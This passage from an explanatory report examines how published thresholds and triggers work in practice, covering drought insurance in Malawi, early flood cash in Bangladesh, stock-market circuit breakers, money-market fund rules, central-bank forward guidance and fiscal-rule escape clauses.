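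The correction made the index more accurate, but it also rewrote the contract after the drought. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the campaign group ActionAid, gives conflicting accounts of how the change came about. A senior Malawian official said that the insurer's staff had refused a review and that the government had to appeal to the board. The insurer said there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the crop. It confirmed that the contract had no procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. Germany, one of the insurer's financial backers, did not want the case to become a precedent for negotiating payments when the agreed conditions had not been met.

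Germany's concern was reasonable, because investors will charge for the risk or leave if insured governments can reopen the formula whenever it produces no payment. But without any review, Malawi would have borne the whole cost of an outdated assumption. ActionAid noted that some insurance schemes for farmers keep a separate fund for droughts that the index plainly misses. This allows a correction without reopening the main contract, though someone still has to decide which droughts qualify.

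The insurance payout reached Malawi in January 2017, according to Reeves, several months after the government had planned to use it to distribute food. It covered about 2 percent of the estimated $395 million cost of the response. Even after the correction, the model's estimate was less than a third of the official count. Reeves points out that the model left out rising food prices and the effects of the previous year's floods and drought. ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance and would rather governments spend on social programmes. The insurer rejected ActionAid's findings, according to VOA.

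Malawi had a similar problem with an earlier contract, which used an average drought index for the whole country. It never paid, because whenever one region had a drought, others had adequate rain. If half the country gets 50 percent of its normal rain and the other half gets 130 percent, the national average is 90 percent, which hides the drought. Malawi did not renew its policy with African Risk Capacity for the following season, but it later bought cover again. In August 2024 it received $11.2 million after another drought, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*.

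### Paying before the flood

Aid agencies can also release money when a disaster such as a flood is forecast, so that people can prepare for it instead of only recovering from it. This practice, called *anticipatory action* or forecast-based finance, needs money set aside in advance, a list of people to pay and a trigger that everyone has agreed on.

The United Nations tried this on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020, with two triggers based on one gauging station. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how they worked. The readiness trigger required a forecast, made 10 days ahead, of a more than 50 percent chance that the river would stay above its one-in-five-year flow for three days. That forecast came on July 4, and staff of the UN's World Food Programme began phoning households to check their details. The activation trigger required a forecast,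 made five days ahead, that the water would reach 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. That forecast came on July 11, which committed the agency to sending the money.

Splitting the trigger into two stages let the agency act on weak evidence when a mistake would do little harm. A false alarm at the first stage would have wasted some phone calls. A false alarm at the second stage would have left the agency with less money for the next flood, but the cash would still have gone to very poor families.

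The agency sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food. More than half received it on July 14, and on average the money arrived seven days before the water peaked locally. After the previous severe flood, in 2019, similar UN-funded aid had arrived about 100 days after the peak.

Pople and colleagues surveyed the households three months after the payments. Children in families that had received cash were 5 percent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7 percent higher life satisfaction. In a later survey that relied on recall, recipients were 62 percent less likely to report having gone a whole day without eating during the floods. They were also more likely to have moved family members and livestock to safety. The cash may have helped them pay for this, or its arrival may have served as a warning.

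The researchers could not assign the cash at random during an emergency, so they compared recipients with households on the same lists that missed out because they had no working account with bKash, the only mobile-payment company the agency used. The two groups looked similar, but the researchers had little information on income or wealth, and families with a working account may differ in ways that also help them through a flood. The study also compared early cash with no cash at that point, so it cannot show whether the same money would have done as much good later.

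Randomised trials have since tested the timing of payments. Christian, Dunsch and Heirman (2025) compared cash sent within days of a flood in Bangladesh and Nepal with the same amount sent months later. The early payments produced overall gains in food security and psychological well-being, which suggests that paying early does more than bring the same benefits forward. In Nepal, the triggers were met three days before severe flooding in October 2022, and the World Food Programme had planned to give $117 to each of about 12,500 households. *Acting before disaster strikes*, by Burke, Balana and Clingain, compared cash sent before a flood in northeast Nigeria with cash sent after its peak. Families who received it earlier took more precautions, invested more in productive assets and relied less on harmful ways of coping.

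Acting early makes it harder to pay the right people. In Bangladesh, forecasts for a single gauge triggered cash payments across 131 local areas, but satellite images later showed that the flood peaked at widely different times in different villages. The agency aimed to reach 40,000 households but paid fewer than 60 percent of them, partly because it had time to hire only one payment company. The trigger worked on schedule, and more households might have received the money if the agency had signed up other companies before the flood season.

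## Halting markets when investors can see the trigger coming

A share index may fall faster when a trading halt is near, because investors who want to avoid being locked in can sell early and push the index past the threshold. Catastrophe bonds don't have this problem, since an approaching payout has no effect on a hurricane's course. Regulators have faced the problem in stock markets, where researchers dispute its size, and in money-market funds, where the evidence is stronger.

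### The US circuit breaker

A *market-wide circuit breaker* stops trading in all shares when prices fall too far in a day, to give investors time to absorb the news and buyers time to appear. The US rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute pause can happen only once a day, and not in the last 35 minutes of trading. Software checks the index every second, so nobody has to decide whether to halt.

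The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the several revisions that led to the present thresholds. The exchanges wrote the first rule in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average had fallen 22.6 percent in one day. They set the thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points, which then equalled 12 and 19 percent. As share prices rose, those falls became smaller in percentage terms. By early 1997 a 250-point drop was less than 4 percent, and the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. The breaker first halted trading that October, when the Dow was down only 4.54 percent. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, noted that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt.

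In 1998 the exchanges switched the thresholds for halting trading from points to percentages, so that they would not become easier to trigger as prices rose. They chose declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent. On May 6, 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny, but the drop was too small to trigger a market-wide halt. The exchanges then adopted the current thresholds in 2012.

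The new rule first applied in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

| Date | Start of halt | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges followed the rule each time and stopped trading in all 9,000 or so listed securities. The one delay was at CME, the main futures exchange, where staff halted share-index contracts manually after hearing of the breach on a conference call. They were about a minute late, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

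South Korea's circuit breaker has fired far more often. According to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%*, it triggers when the KOSPI, the main share index, falls 8, 15 and 20 percent, and the 8 percent fall must last a minute. On November 6, 2026, the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes from 9:03 a.m. IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* reports that the index fell as much as 8.7 percent and closed down 6 percent. It was the tenth halt of the year, by the count in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). By comparison, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent or more within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. Two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up more than half of the KOSPI, so bad news about one industry can halt the whole market.

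### The magnet effect

Economists call the rush towards a threshold the *magnet effect*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) studied it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* by solving a model of a stock market with and without a circuit breaker.

Investors in the model disagree about a share's prospects, and the optimists borrow to buy more of it. They can carry the debt as long as they can sell when the price falls. They cannot sell during a halt, so they have to cut their holdings before it begins. The pessimists will buy those shares only at a lower price, so the market price moves towards what they would pay as the threshold approaches. Bad news now lowers the value of the share and also makes a halt more likely. The price therefore reacts more strongly to each piece of news, and this extra volatility raises the chance of a halt.

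Higher volatility can make a halt much more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index is down 6 percent, a 7 percent fall triggers a halt, and the index's random movements over an hour have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The chance of a halt within the hour is about 5 percent. If fear of a halt doubles the standard deviation to 1 point, the chance rises to about 32 percent.

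The model does not imply that every circuit breaker is harmful. Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) quotes an earlier abstract that says the effect on investors' welfare depends on why they trade. A halt hurts them if most are trading to share risk, but it can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation. Regulators would have to know the mix of motives on the day of a crash, which is hard to observe.

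### What happened near 7 percent

Chen and his colleagues report that market data support their predictions. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy likewise observed that the falls of March 2020 appeared to accelerate as the market neared the threshold. Chen told MIT Sloan he wondered whether so many pauses were necessary while the market was absorbing a major shock.

The exchanges and trading firms in the MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. They noted that the index kept falling after each halt, which suggested to them that it was heading for a level unrelated to the threshold. This is weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns the speed of the fall before a halt. Their better example is March 11, when the index fell 6.07 percent and reversed before reaching 7 percent.

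The WFE, the exchanges' global trade association, studied trades and quotes around the four halts. Its researchers found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, rather than rushing to sell, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. Exchanges designed and run the breakers, so they have an interest in this result, but the study does address whether traders rush to sell as a trigger approaches. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. It compared affected and unaffected trading and found that halts increased volatility and trading costs immediately after markets reopened, but also brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most.

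Four halts are too few to show whether the magnet effect exists, and three of them came within six minutes of the opening. Share-index futures had already hit their 5 percent limit overnight on those three days, so much of the fall came from news that arrived while the stock market was closed. The index approached the threshold gradually, over about two hours, only on March 18. Nobody has tested the 20 percent threshold, where the magnet effect may be strongest because investors who wait too long cannot trade again until the next day.

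### Four days in China

China's circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of 2016, paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The index hit both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day of the year, and again on January 7, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule starting the next day.

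*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, made prices slower to adjust to news and increased volatility. A committee that advised the SEC in 2016 cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market's fall neared 7 percent, because investors wanted to trade before trading stopped.

The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart. Investors who returned after the first pause knew that a slightly larger fall would lock them in until the next day. The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997. When trading resumed after the first halt, another 200-point fall in the Dow would end trading for the day, and the Dow fell that far in 24 minutes. The first two US thresholds are now 6 percentage points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

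### The line at 30 percent

A money-market fund takes cash from companies and households and lends it for short periods. Investors expect to withdraw their money on demand, much as they would from a bank account. *Prime* funds lend mainly to banks and companies and cannot easily sell those loans in a crisis. After investors rushed to withdraw from prime funds in 2008, the SEC required the funds to keep at least 30 percent of their assets in *weekly liquid assets*, meaning cash, government debt and other assets that turn into cash within a week.

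In 2014 the SEC adopted a rule that let a money market fund charge departing investors up to 2 percent or block withdrawals for up to ten business days once its weekly liquid assets fell below 30 percent of its total assets. Each fund could decide whether to use these powers. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, expected them to reduce the risk of runs. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that they "could actually increase an investor's incentive to redeem", and two of the five commissioners voted against the reform. The rule took effect in October 2016.

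An example illustrates Stein's concern. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, including $4 billion of weekly liquid assets. If investors withdraw $1.43 billion, a seventh of the fund, and the fund pays them from its liquid assets, it has $2.57 billion of those assets left. That is 30 percent of the remaining $8.57 billion, so the fund has reached the threshold. Funds had to publish this percentage every day, so each investor could see how close it was to the threshold and guess that others were watching it too.

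During the two weeks from March 9, 2020, investors took $96 billion, about 30 percent of assets, out of prime funds for institutions. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, used daily data to test whether the rule had made the run worse. Their basic equation, simplified, is

daily flow = β₁ × crisis + β₂ × liquid share + β₃ × crisis × liquid share + other factors.

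The flow is the percentage change in a fund's assets. *Crisis* equals 1 from March 9 to 20 and 0 in the month before, and the liquid share is the latest published figure that investors could have seen. β₃, which was about 0.14, measures how much more the liquid share mattered in the crisis. In normal times, flows did not depend on the liquid share. In the crisis, a fund whose liquid share was 6.5 percentage points lower lost roughly an extra 0.9 percent of its assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow.

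The effect was stronger for funds closer to the threshold. For funds below 40 percent, a 6.5-point drop was associated with extra outflows of about 2 percent a day, a third more than for funds above 50 percent.

Investors might have been leaving the funds that were most likely to run out of cash. To check, Li and colleagues looked at *daily* liquid assets, which a fund can turn into cash overnight. Investors worried about getting paid should care about these at least as much, but a low level could not trigger fees or blocked withdrawals, and it had no significant effect on flows. They also examined the 2008 run, before the fees and blocks existed. Outflows were about as large then, but they did not accelerate as liquid assets ran down (β₃ was only 0.02).

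The 2008 comparison is less conclusive than it looks. The official measure did not exist then, so the researchers had to estimate it from weekly data. The 30 percent minimum did not exist either, and investors in 2020 might have worried about funds close to breaching it even without the threat of fees. Daily liquid assets also had a legal minimum, of 10 percent, and outflows did not speed up near it, which partly addresses the second problem. The researchers conclude only that the rule "might have exacerbated" the run.

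Only one fund, run by Northern Trust, fell below the line, and it did not charge a fee or block withdrawals. Investors kept leaving, and the fund decided in July to close. The damage in March therefore came from investors expecting fees or blocked withdrawals, which no fund imposed.

Sponsors of other funds bought assets from them to keep the funds' liquid assets above 30 percent. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Goldman Sachs bought $1.4 billion of assets from one of its funds and $391 million from another, and Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion from one of its funds. The liquid assets were meant to pay departing investors, but spending them moved a fund closer to the 30 percent threshold and gave the remaining investors a reason to leave.

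The run stopped after March 23, when the Federal Reserve began lending to banks that bought assets from the funds. Funds sold about $53 billion of assets this way in seven business days. Similar offshore funds that could not use the lending programme recovered more slowly.

### Making the threshold less dangerous

A visible threshold can bring on the event it was meant to prevent if the people affected can watch the indicator approach it and their early reactions push the indicator closer. Banks' convertible bonds carry a similar risk because holders may sell as the bank's capital ratio falls.

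Investors also seem more likely to rush out when the response is harsher. A 15-minute pause does most investors little harm, and the evidence that they rush to avoid it is mixed. A company that loses access to its cash for ten business days may miss its payroll, and investors in the funds withdrew their money to avoid even a small chance of this. Regulators and central banks have tried several ways to weaken the incentive to leave early, each with a drawback.

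| Change | Where | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold further away | US exchanges, 1998 | The breaker missed the crash of May 2010 |
| Shorten the halt | US pauses, cut in stages from an hour or more to 15 minutes | Buyers have less time to appear |
| Add a mild first step | South Korea's "sidecar", which pauses only computerised program trading | Traders have one more threshold to anticipate |
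| Lend in a crisis | Federal Reserve, 2020 | Funds may take more risk if they expect to be rescued |
| Remove the threshold and require larger reserves | SEC, 2023 | Funds earn less for investors in calm periods |

South Korea used the milder step, known as a sidecar, on December 4, 2026, pausing program trading for five minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The sidecar applies once index futures have been down 5 percent for a minute. The KOSPI was down about 4.5 percent, well short of the drop that triggers a full halt.

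The SEC's 2023 reform removed funds' power to block withdrawals and ended the link between fees and weekly liquid assets. It also raised the required share of those assets from 30 to 50 percent. Prime funds for institutions must now generally charge a fee when a day's net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of assets. Investors cannot see the day's total before they decide, so this threshold gives them less reason to rush to withdraw before it is crossed, though they may still try to leave a day early if they expect heavy withdrawals.

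Two other designs remain proposals. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a mathematical model to argue that tying a halt to volatility instead of a price level would weaken the magnet effect, because investors would find it harder to tell how close the halt was. That would also make it harder for them to plan. In 2013, McCabe and colleagues proposed that money-market funds impose a delay before investors could withdraw a small part of their recent balance. The delay would apply every day, so nobody could escape it by leaving just before a crisis, but investors would lose instant access to some of their money even when the fund was safe.

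## Tying interest rates to published thresholds

Investors who expect a trading halt can trigger it by selling early. With interest rates, central banks sometimes want investors to act early, and they publish the conditions for changing rates to encourage it. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) directly controls only a very short-term rate, the *federal funds rate*, at which banks lend to each other overnight. But if investors expect that rate to stay near zero for three years, they will accept a lower return on a three-year bond today, which makes borrowing cheaper immediately.

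The Fed and the Bank of England each published an unemployment threshold after the 2008 crisis, and each replaced it when unemployment fell faster than expected. In 2020 the Fed published new conditions for raising rates, and under them it kept rates near zero while inflation rose past 5 percent.

### A formula for the interest rate

The economist John Taylor proposed the best-known interest-rate rule in 1993. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* gives it as

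R = r + π + 0.5(π − π\*) + 0.5(y − yᴾ).

R is the federal funds rate that the rule prescribes, π is inflation over the past year, and π\* is the inflation target. The last bracket is the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's *potential*, its output when it fully uses its workers and equipment. r is the neutral rate, the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy in the long run. Taylor set both r and π\* at 2 percent. If inflation is 4 percent and output is 1 percent above potential, the rule prescribes 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5 percent.

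When inflation rises by one percentage point, the prescribed interest rate rises by one and a half. Borrowing therefore costs more even after adjusting for inflation, which slows spending. The response is gradual, like the ramp in a fishing rule, so there is no single threshold to dispute.

Economists have since proposed many variants. The table applies four of them to the same economy, assuming last quarter's rate was 3 percent and output has grown 2 percent over the past year.

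| Rule | Calculation | Prescribed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | As above | 7.5% |
| Balanced-approach | Doubles the weight on output | 8% |
| Inertial | 85% of last quarter's rate plus 15% of the balanced-approach rate | 3.75% |
| First-difference | Last quarter's rate plus a tenth of the inflation overshoot and a tenth of output growth | 3.4% |

A central bank that wanted to bind itself would have to choose one of these, a measure of inflation, and an estimate of potential output. The result also depends heavily on the neutral rate, r. With r at 0.5 percent instead of 2, Taylor's own formula gives 6 percent.

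### The argument over binding the central bank

Supporters of rules argue that unpredictable policy unsettles financial markets and that a formula would give Congress a benchmark for judging the Fed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). Another argument for rules is time inconsistency, meaning that a central bank that has promised low inflation may later be tempted to accept higher inflation to raise employment. In *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, Taylor (1993) called it practically impossible to follow any formula mechanically and looked for a way to keep the idea of a rule without doing so.

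Taylor later argued that the Fed had contributed to the housing boom by holding rates well below his formula from about 2003 to 2005. He supported legislation requiring the Fed to publish a rule of its own choosing and explain any departure from it. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2015, but it never became law.

*Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) offers some support. Using the data that policymakers in nine countries had at the time, it finds that economies were more stable, mainly in their inflation, when interest rates stayed closer to what rules prescribed. It also finds signs that the change in policy came before the change in stability. But none of these central banks had bound itself to a formula, so the result supports predictable policy more than legal commitment.

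Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist who later helped set his country's interest rates, argued in 2003 that a central bank should commit to its goals instead of a formula. It should forecast inflation and output under several possible paths for interest rates and pick the path that best meets the goals. A formula with two variables leaves out everything else forecasters know, such as signs of a banking crisis.

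Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, wrote after leaving office that policy should be systematic but not automatic. He recalculated Taylor's rule with a different measure of inflation and twice the weight on output, and most of the Fed's supposed error in the early 2000s disappeared. So the dispute over whether the Fed departed from the rule is partly about which version is right. The Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Policy and the Taylor Rule* adds that if the Fed's mistake was failing to spot the housing bubble, a rule that relied on forecasts would probably have led to the same mistake.

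In practice, Fed staff report the prescriptions of several rules to policymakers before each meeting, and policymakers weigh them with other information.

### Thresholds, not triggers

By the end of 2008 the Fed had cut its rate almost to zero, and in 2009 most of the standard rules prescribed rates below zero. The Fed therefore tried to lower expectations of future rates. It first said rates would stay low for "some time" and then for "an extended period". In August 2011 it gave a date, mid-2013, which it later pushed back to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. Bernanke acknowledged in *Communication and Monetary Policy* (2013) that the public could not tell from a date how policy would change if the economy did.

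In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as all three held:

- unemployment remained above 6.5 percent
- the Fed projected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead
- people's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable

Bernanke called these conditions "thresholds, not triggers". A trigger would have required the Fed to raise rates when unemployment reached 6.5 percent, whereas crossing the threshold only allowed policymakers to start considering a rise. At the press conference excerpted by the blog EconomicGreenfield (2012), he described 6.5 percent as a "guide post" for the earliest point at which tightening could begin. The Fed told investors what it would refrain from doing while unemployment was above that level, but left open what it would do below it.

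One labour-market indicator was enough because the committee still had to look at hiring and wages before raising rates. Unemployment can fall without anyone finding work. If 8 of 100 people in the labour force have no job and two of them stop looking, unemployment drops from 8 to 6.1 percent. That would be a poor reason to raise rates automatically, but a committee can allow for it. The Fed gave no number for ending its bond purchases because it understood their effects less well.

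The conditions also let public expectations help the economy. Bad news about jobs led investors to expect the threshold to be reached later, so long-term interest rates would fall and support the economy without a new decision by the Fed.

Unemployment fell faster than policymakers had forecast. In September 2013, the president of the Chicago Fed expected it to reach 6.5 percent in early to mid-2015 (Evans 2013), but by March 2014 it was already 6.7 percent. The Fed had begun to loosen its guidance in December 2013, when it said that rates would probably stay near zero "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5 percent (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*, 2013). On March 19, 2014, it removed the numerical thresholds and promised to assess "a wide range of information" (Federal Reserve 2014).

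Janet Yellen, the new chair, defended the old guidance as useful. She explained in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014) that people now wanted to know how the Fed would decide on rates once unemployment was below the threshold, which the old guidance did not cover. Every voting member agreed that the numerical thresholds should be dropped, according to the minutes in Fox Business' *Excerpt on policy from March 18-19 FOMC minutes*. But Narayana Kocherlakota, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, dissented from the new wording because he thought it weakened the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 percent.

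The Fed rewrote its guidance but broke no promise, because the guidance had never required it to raise interest rates once unemployment crossed the threshold. Unemployment fell below 6.5 percent that spring, and the Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent. Kocherlakota's objection still has force, because outsiders could check whether policymakers had respected the 6.5 percent threshold but cannot do the same for decisions based on a wide range of information.

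### Seven percent in Britain

The Bank of England announced a similar policy in August 2013. Its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains that the Monetary Policy Committee intended not to raise its interest rate, then 0.5 percent, until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Unemployment had been around 8 percent since mid-2009. The Bank also called the 7 percent figure a threshold, not a trigger.

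The plan had three escape clauses, which the Bank called *knockouts*. The promise would lapse if the committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher, if medium-term inflation expectations were no longer anchored to the target, or if a separate committee judged that low rates threatened financial stability in a way regulators could not contain.

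The Bank chose unemployment because the figures are widely understood, fairly stable and rarely revised by much, but these qualities did not make it easy to forecast. The Bank did not expect unemployment to fall to 7 percent until 2016, according to The Independent's *Mark Carney switches forward guidance rules*. In December 2013 the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, still expected this to happen in the second quarter of 2015, according to its *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013). In January 2014 forecasters surveyed by Reuters expected it in February 2015, according to minutes from the Bank of England (2014). Unemployment was below 7 percent in the figures for February 2014.

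The error came from productivity, or output per worker, which the Bank had expected to recover along with demand. Productivity affects how fast growth lowers unemployment, so a forecast can be right about growth and still be years out on when unemployment will reach a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output grows 3 percent in a year and the labour force grows 0.5 percent. If productivity rises 2 percent, employment needs to grow by only about 1 percent, and unemployment falls from 8 to about 7.5 percent. If productivity does not rise, employment has to grow by 3 percent, and unemployment falls to about 5.7 percent.

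In February 2014 Carney announced a "new phase" of guidance, which relied on the Bank's broader judgement of how much spare capacity remained. Inflation was back at its 2 percent target, and the Bank saw no need to raise rates. It kept its rate at 0.5 percent or lower until August 2018, more than four years after unemployment had crossed the threshold.

The wrong forecast therefore did not cause a wrong rate decision, because the Bank did not have to act at 7 percent. It did hurt the Bank's credibility and anyone who had read the threshold as a promise of low rates until 2016. An automatic trigger would have been much worse, because it would have forced a rate rise while employment was still recovering and inflation was under control.

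Steil and Walker had argued in *Carney's Forward Garble* that the pledge was meaningless. The 7 percent threshold was nearly two points above the unemployment rate the Bank considered normal in the long run, so few people would have expected an interest rate rise before then anyway. They noted that sterling rose and government bonds fell on the announcement, the reverse of what the Bank would have wanted. The economist Jeffrey Frankel called both central banks' "U-turns" avoidable.

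### Waiting for inflation in 2021

In August 2020, after inflation had mostly stayed below 2 percent for years, the Fed adopted a new framework under which it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time to make up for the shortfall. In September it said it expected to keep its rate near zero until three conditions were all met at once: the labour market had reached what the Fed judged to be maximum employment, inflation had risen to 2 percent, and inflation was on track to moderately exceed 2 percent for some time.

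The Fed's 2012 guidance would lapse if forecast inflation rose too high, whatever the state of the labour market. Under the 2020 version, high inflation alone was not enough to end the guidance. The Fed kept a general escape clause that let it adjust policy if risks emerged, but the clause had no numerical threshold.

Inflation passed 2 percent in March 2021 and was above 5 percent by the end of the year. In December the Fed acknowledged that inflation had exceeded 2 percent for some time but said it would still wait for maximum employment before raising rates. It first raised rates in March 2022, when inflation was above 6 percent and unemployment was below 4 percent. With inflation at 5 percent and output at potential, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 8.5 percent, or 7 percent with the lower neutral rate.

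Critics argue that the guidance delayed rate increases. Policymakers had promised to wait for a full recovery in employment before raising rates, and to keep buying bonds until they saw "substantial further progress". They wanted to finish the bond purchases before raising rates, but didn't begin reducing them until November 2021. Each promise added months, and breaking one would have made the next less believable.

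One reply is that the Fed raised rates late because of its forecast, not its guidance. In September 2021 the median Fed policymaker expected inflation of 2.2 percent in 2022, and it was nearly 6. Policymakers who believed that forecast would probably have waited even without guidance. The 2012 conditions offer a rough test. Unemployment fell below 6.5 percent early in 2021, so under the old threshold the Fed would have been free to raise rates a year earlier than it did. But its inflation forecast for 2022 was below the old 2.5 percent limit, so it would have seen little reason to. Inflation also surged in countries that raised rates sooner. The Bank of England raised its rate in December 2021, and British inflation still peaked at 11.1 percent, though energy prices hit Britain harder.

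The guidance probably mattered most in the last months of 2021. By December policymakers had raised their inflation forecasts and were planning several rate rises for 2022, but the employment condition and the unfinished bond purchases still kept them from starting. That suggests a delay of a few months, which is too short to account for most of the inflation.

The Fed revised its framework in August 2025 and returned to aiming for 2 percent inflation without making up for earlier periods of low inflation. Jerome Powell, then the chair, said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant because the inflation that came was neither deliberate nor moderate. The revised framework sets no numerical threshold for raising or cutting rates.

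### A trigger that demands a letter

Britain's trigger requires only an open letter. Since 1997, when the government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, the governor has had to write to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its target. The governor must explain why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it and when it expects inflation to return to it. If inflation is still outside the range three months later, the governor must write again.

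No governor had to write a letter for almost ten years, until Mervyn King wrote the first in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1 percent. He had written more than a dozen by early 2012. Inflation was above 3 percent for almost half the time between 2007 and mid-2013. The Bank blamed energy prices, a weaker pound and rises in value added tax, whose effects it expected to be temporary. It kept its rate at 0.5 percent, and in October 2011, with inflation above 5 percent, it expanded its bond purchases to support the economy. Inflation was back below 3 percent by the following summer.

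Under a rule that required higher rates whenever inflation passed 3 percent, the Bank would have had to tighten repeatedly during a weak recovery. Under the letter requirement, it could wait as long as it explained why in public. Governors have complied each time, which is unsurprising because compliance requires only a short letter and some embarrassment. Carney had to write one in February 2015 because inflation was too low, at 0.5 percent.

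Each letter also contains a dated forecast that anyone can check. When Andrew Bailey wrote in September 2021, the Bank expected inflation to rise slightly above 4 percent by the end of the year and thought the pressure would be temporary. Inflation was 5.4 percent in December and peaked in October 2022. Bailey kept writing every few months into 2024, and had to start again in June 2025.

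## Writing an escape clause into a budget rule

The governor of the Bank of England can satisfy the inflation rule by writing a letter, but a finance minister who is about to exceed a deficit limit has to cut spending or raise taxes. In a deep recession or a war, that can do more harm than the extra borrowing would. Most budget rules therefore contain an escape clause. If the clause is too narrow, governments break the rule or evade it, and if it is too broad, they can use it whenever spending is popular.

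### What the rules limit

A *fiscal rule* is a lasting numerical limit on a government's finances, and there are four kinds. Only five countries had formal fiscal rules in the early 1980s, according to the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), which describes an IMF database of 123 economies, one of which no longer has a rule.

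| Kind | What it limits | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt rule | Total government debt, usually as a share of GDP | 60% of GDP in the European Union | Debt also moves with growth, interest rates and exchange rates |
| Budget balance rule | The yearly deficit | 3% of GDP in the European Union | It can force cuts during a recession |
| Expenditure rule | The level or growth of spending | Multi-year spending paths in the EU since 2025 | A government can still run up debt by cutting taxes |
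| Revenue rule | A minimum or maximum for revenue | A minimum for members of the West African monetary union | Revenue rises and falls with the economy |

More than 100 countries have a debt rule, and more than 100 have a budget balance rule. The average country has 2.8 rules, and a government with several may choose to follow the ones that constrain it least.

Some balance rules limit the *structural* deficit, an estimate of what the deficit would be if the economy were producing at its normal capacity, or potential output. If a country has a deficit of 3 percent of GDP, its output is 2 percent below potential, and each point of lost output adds half a point to the deficit, then its structural deficit is 2 percent. Such a rule lets the government borrow more in a mild recession without invoking an escape clause, but the structural deficit, like the interest rate in Taylor's formula, depends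 on an estimate of potential output.

### How often governments stay within the limits

The IMF measures compliance in three ways. The first relies on the judgement of national authorities, regional bodies and the IMF's own country teams. The second compares each year's deficit or debt with the limit and treats any excess as a breach. The third makes the same comparison but counts a year as compliant if the government had activated an escape clause or suspended the rule. A country that ran a deficit of 9 percent of GDP in 2020 under a valid escape clause would fail the second test and pass the third. Some limits bind only at a future date, so a country can be above its debt ceiling today without breaking the law.

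By a simple comparison, countries exceeded their deficit limits 47 percent of the time between 2004 and 2024, and their debt limits 44 percent of the time. Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025) put average compliance at about 60 percent in *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*. The pandemic reduced compliance, but about 60 percent of advanced economies were already breaking their debt rules in the decade before it.

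Several years after the pandemic, about 40 percent of advanced economies and 60 percent of other countries with budget rules were still above their deficit limits, typically by 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP. Debt exceeded its ceiling in most countries, by an average of 25 percent of GDP.

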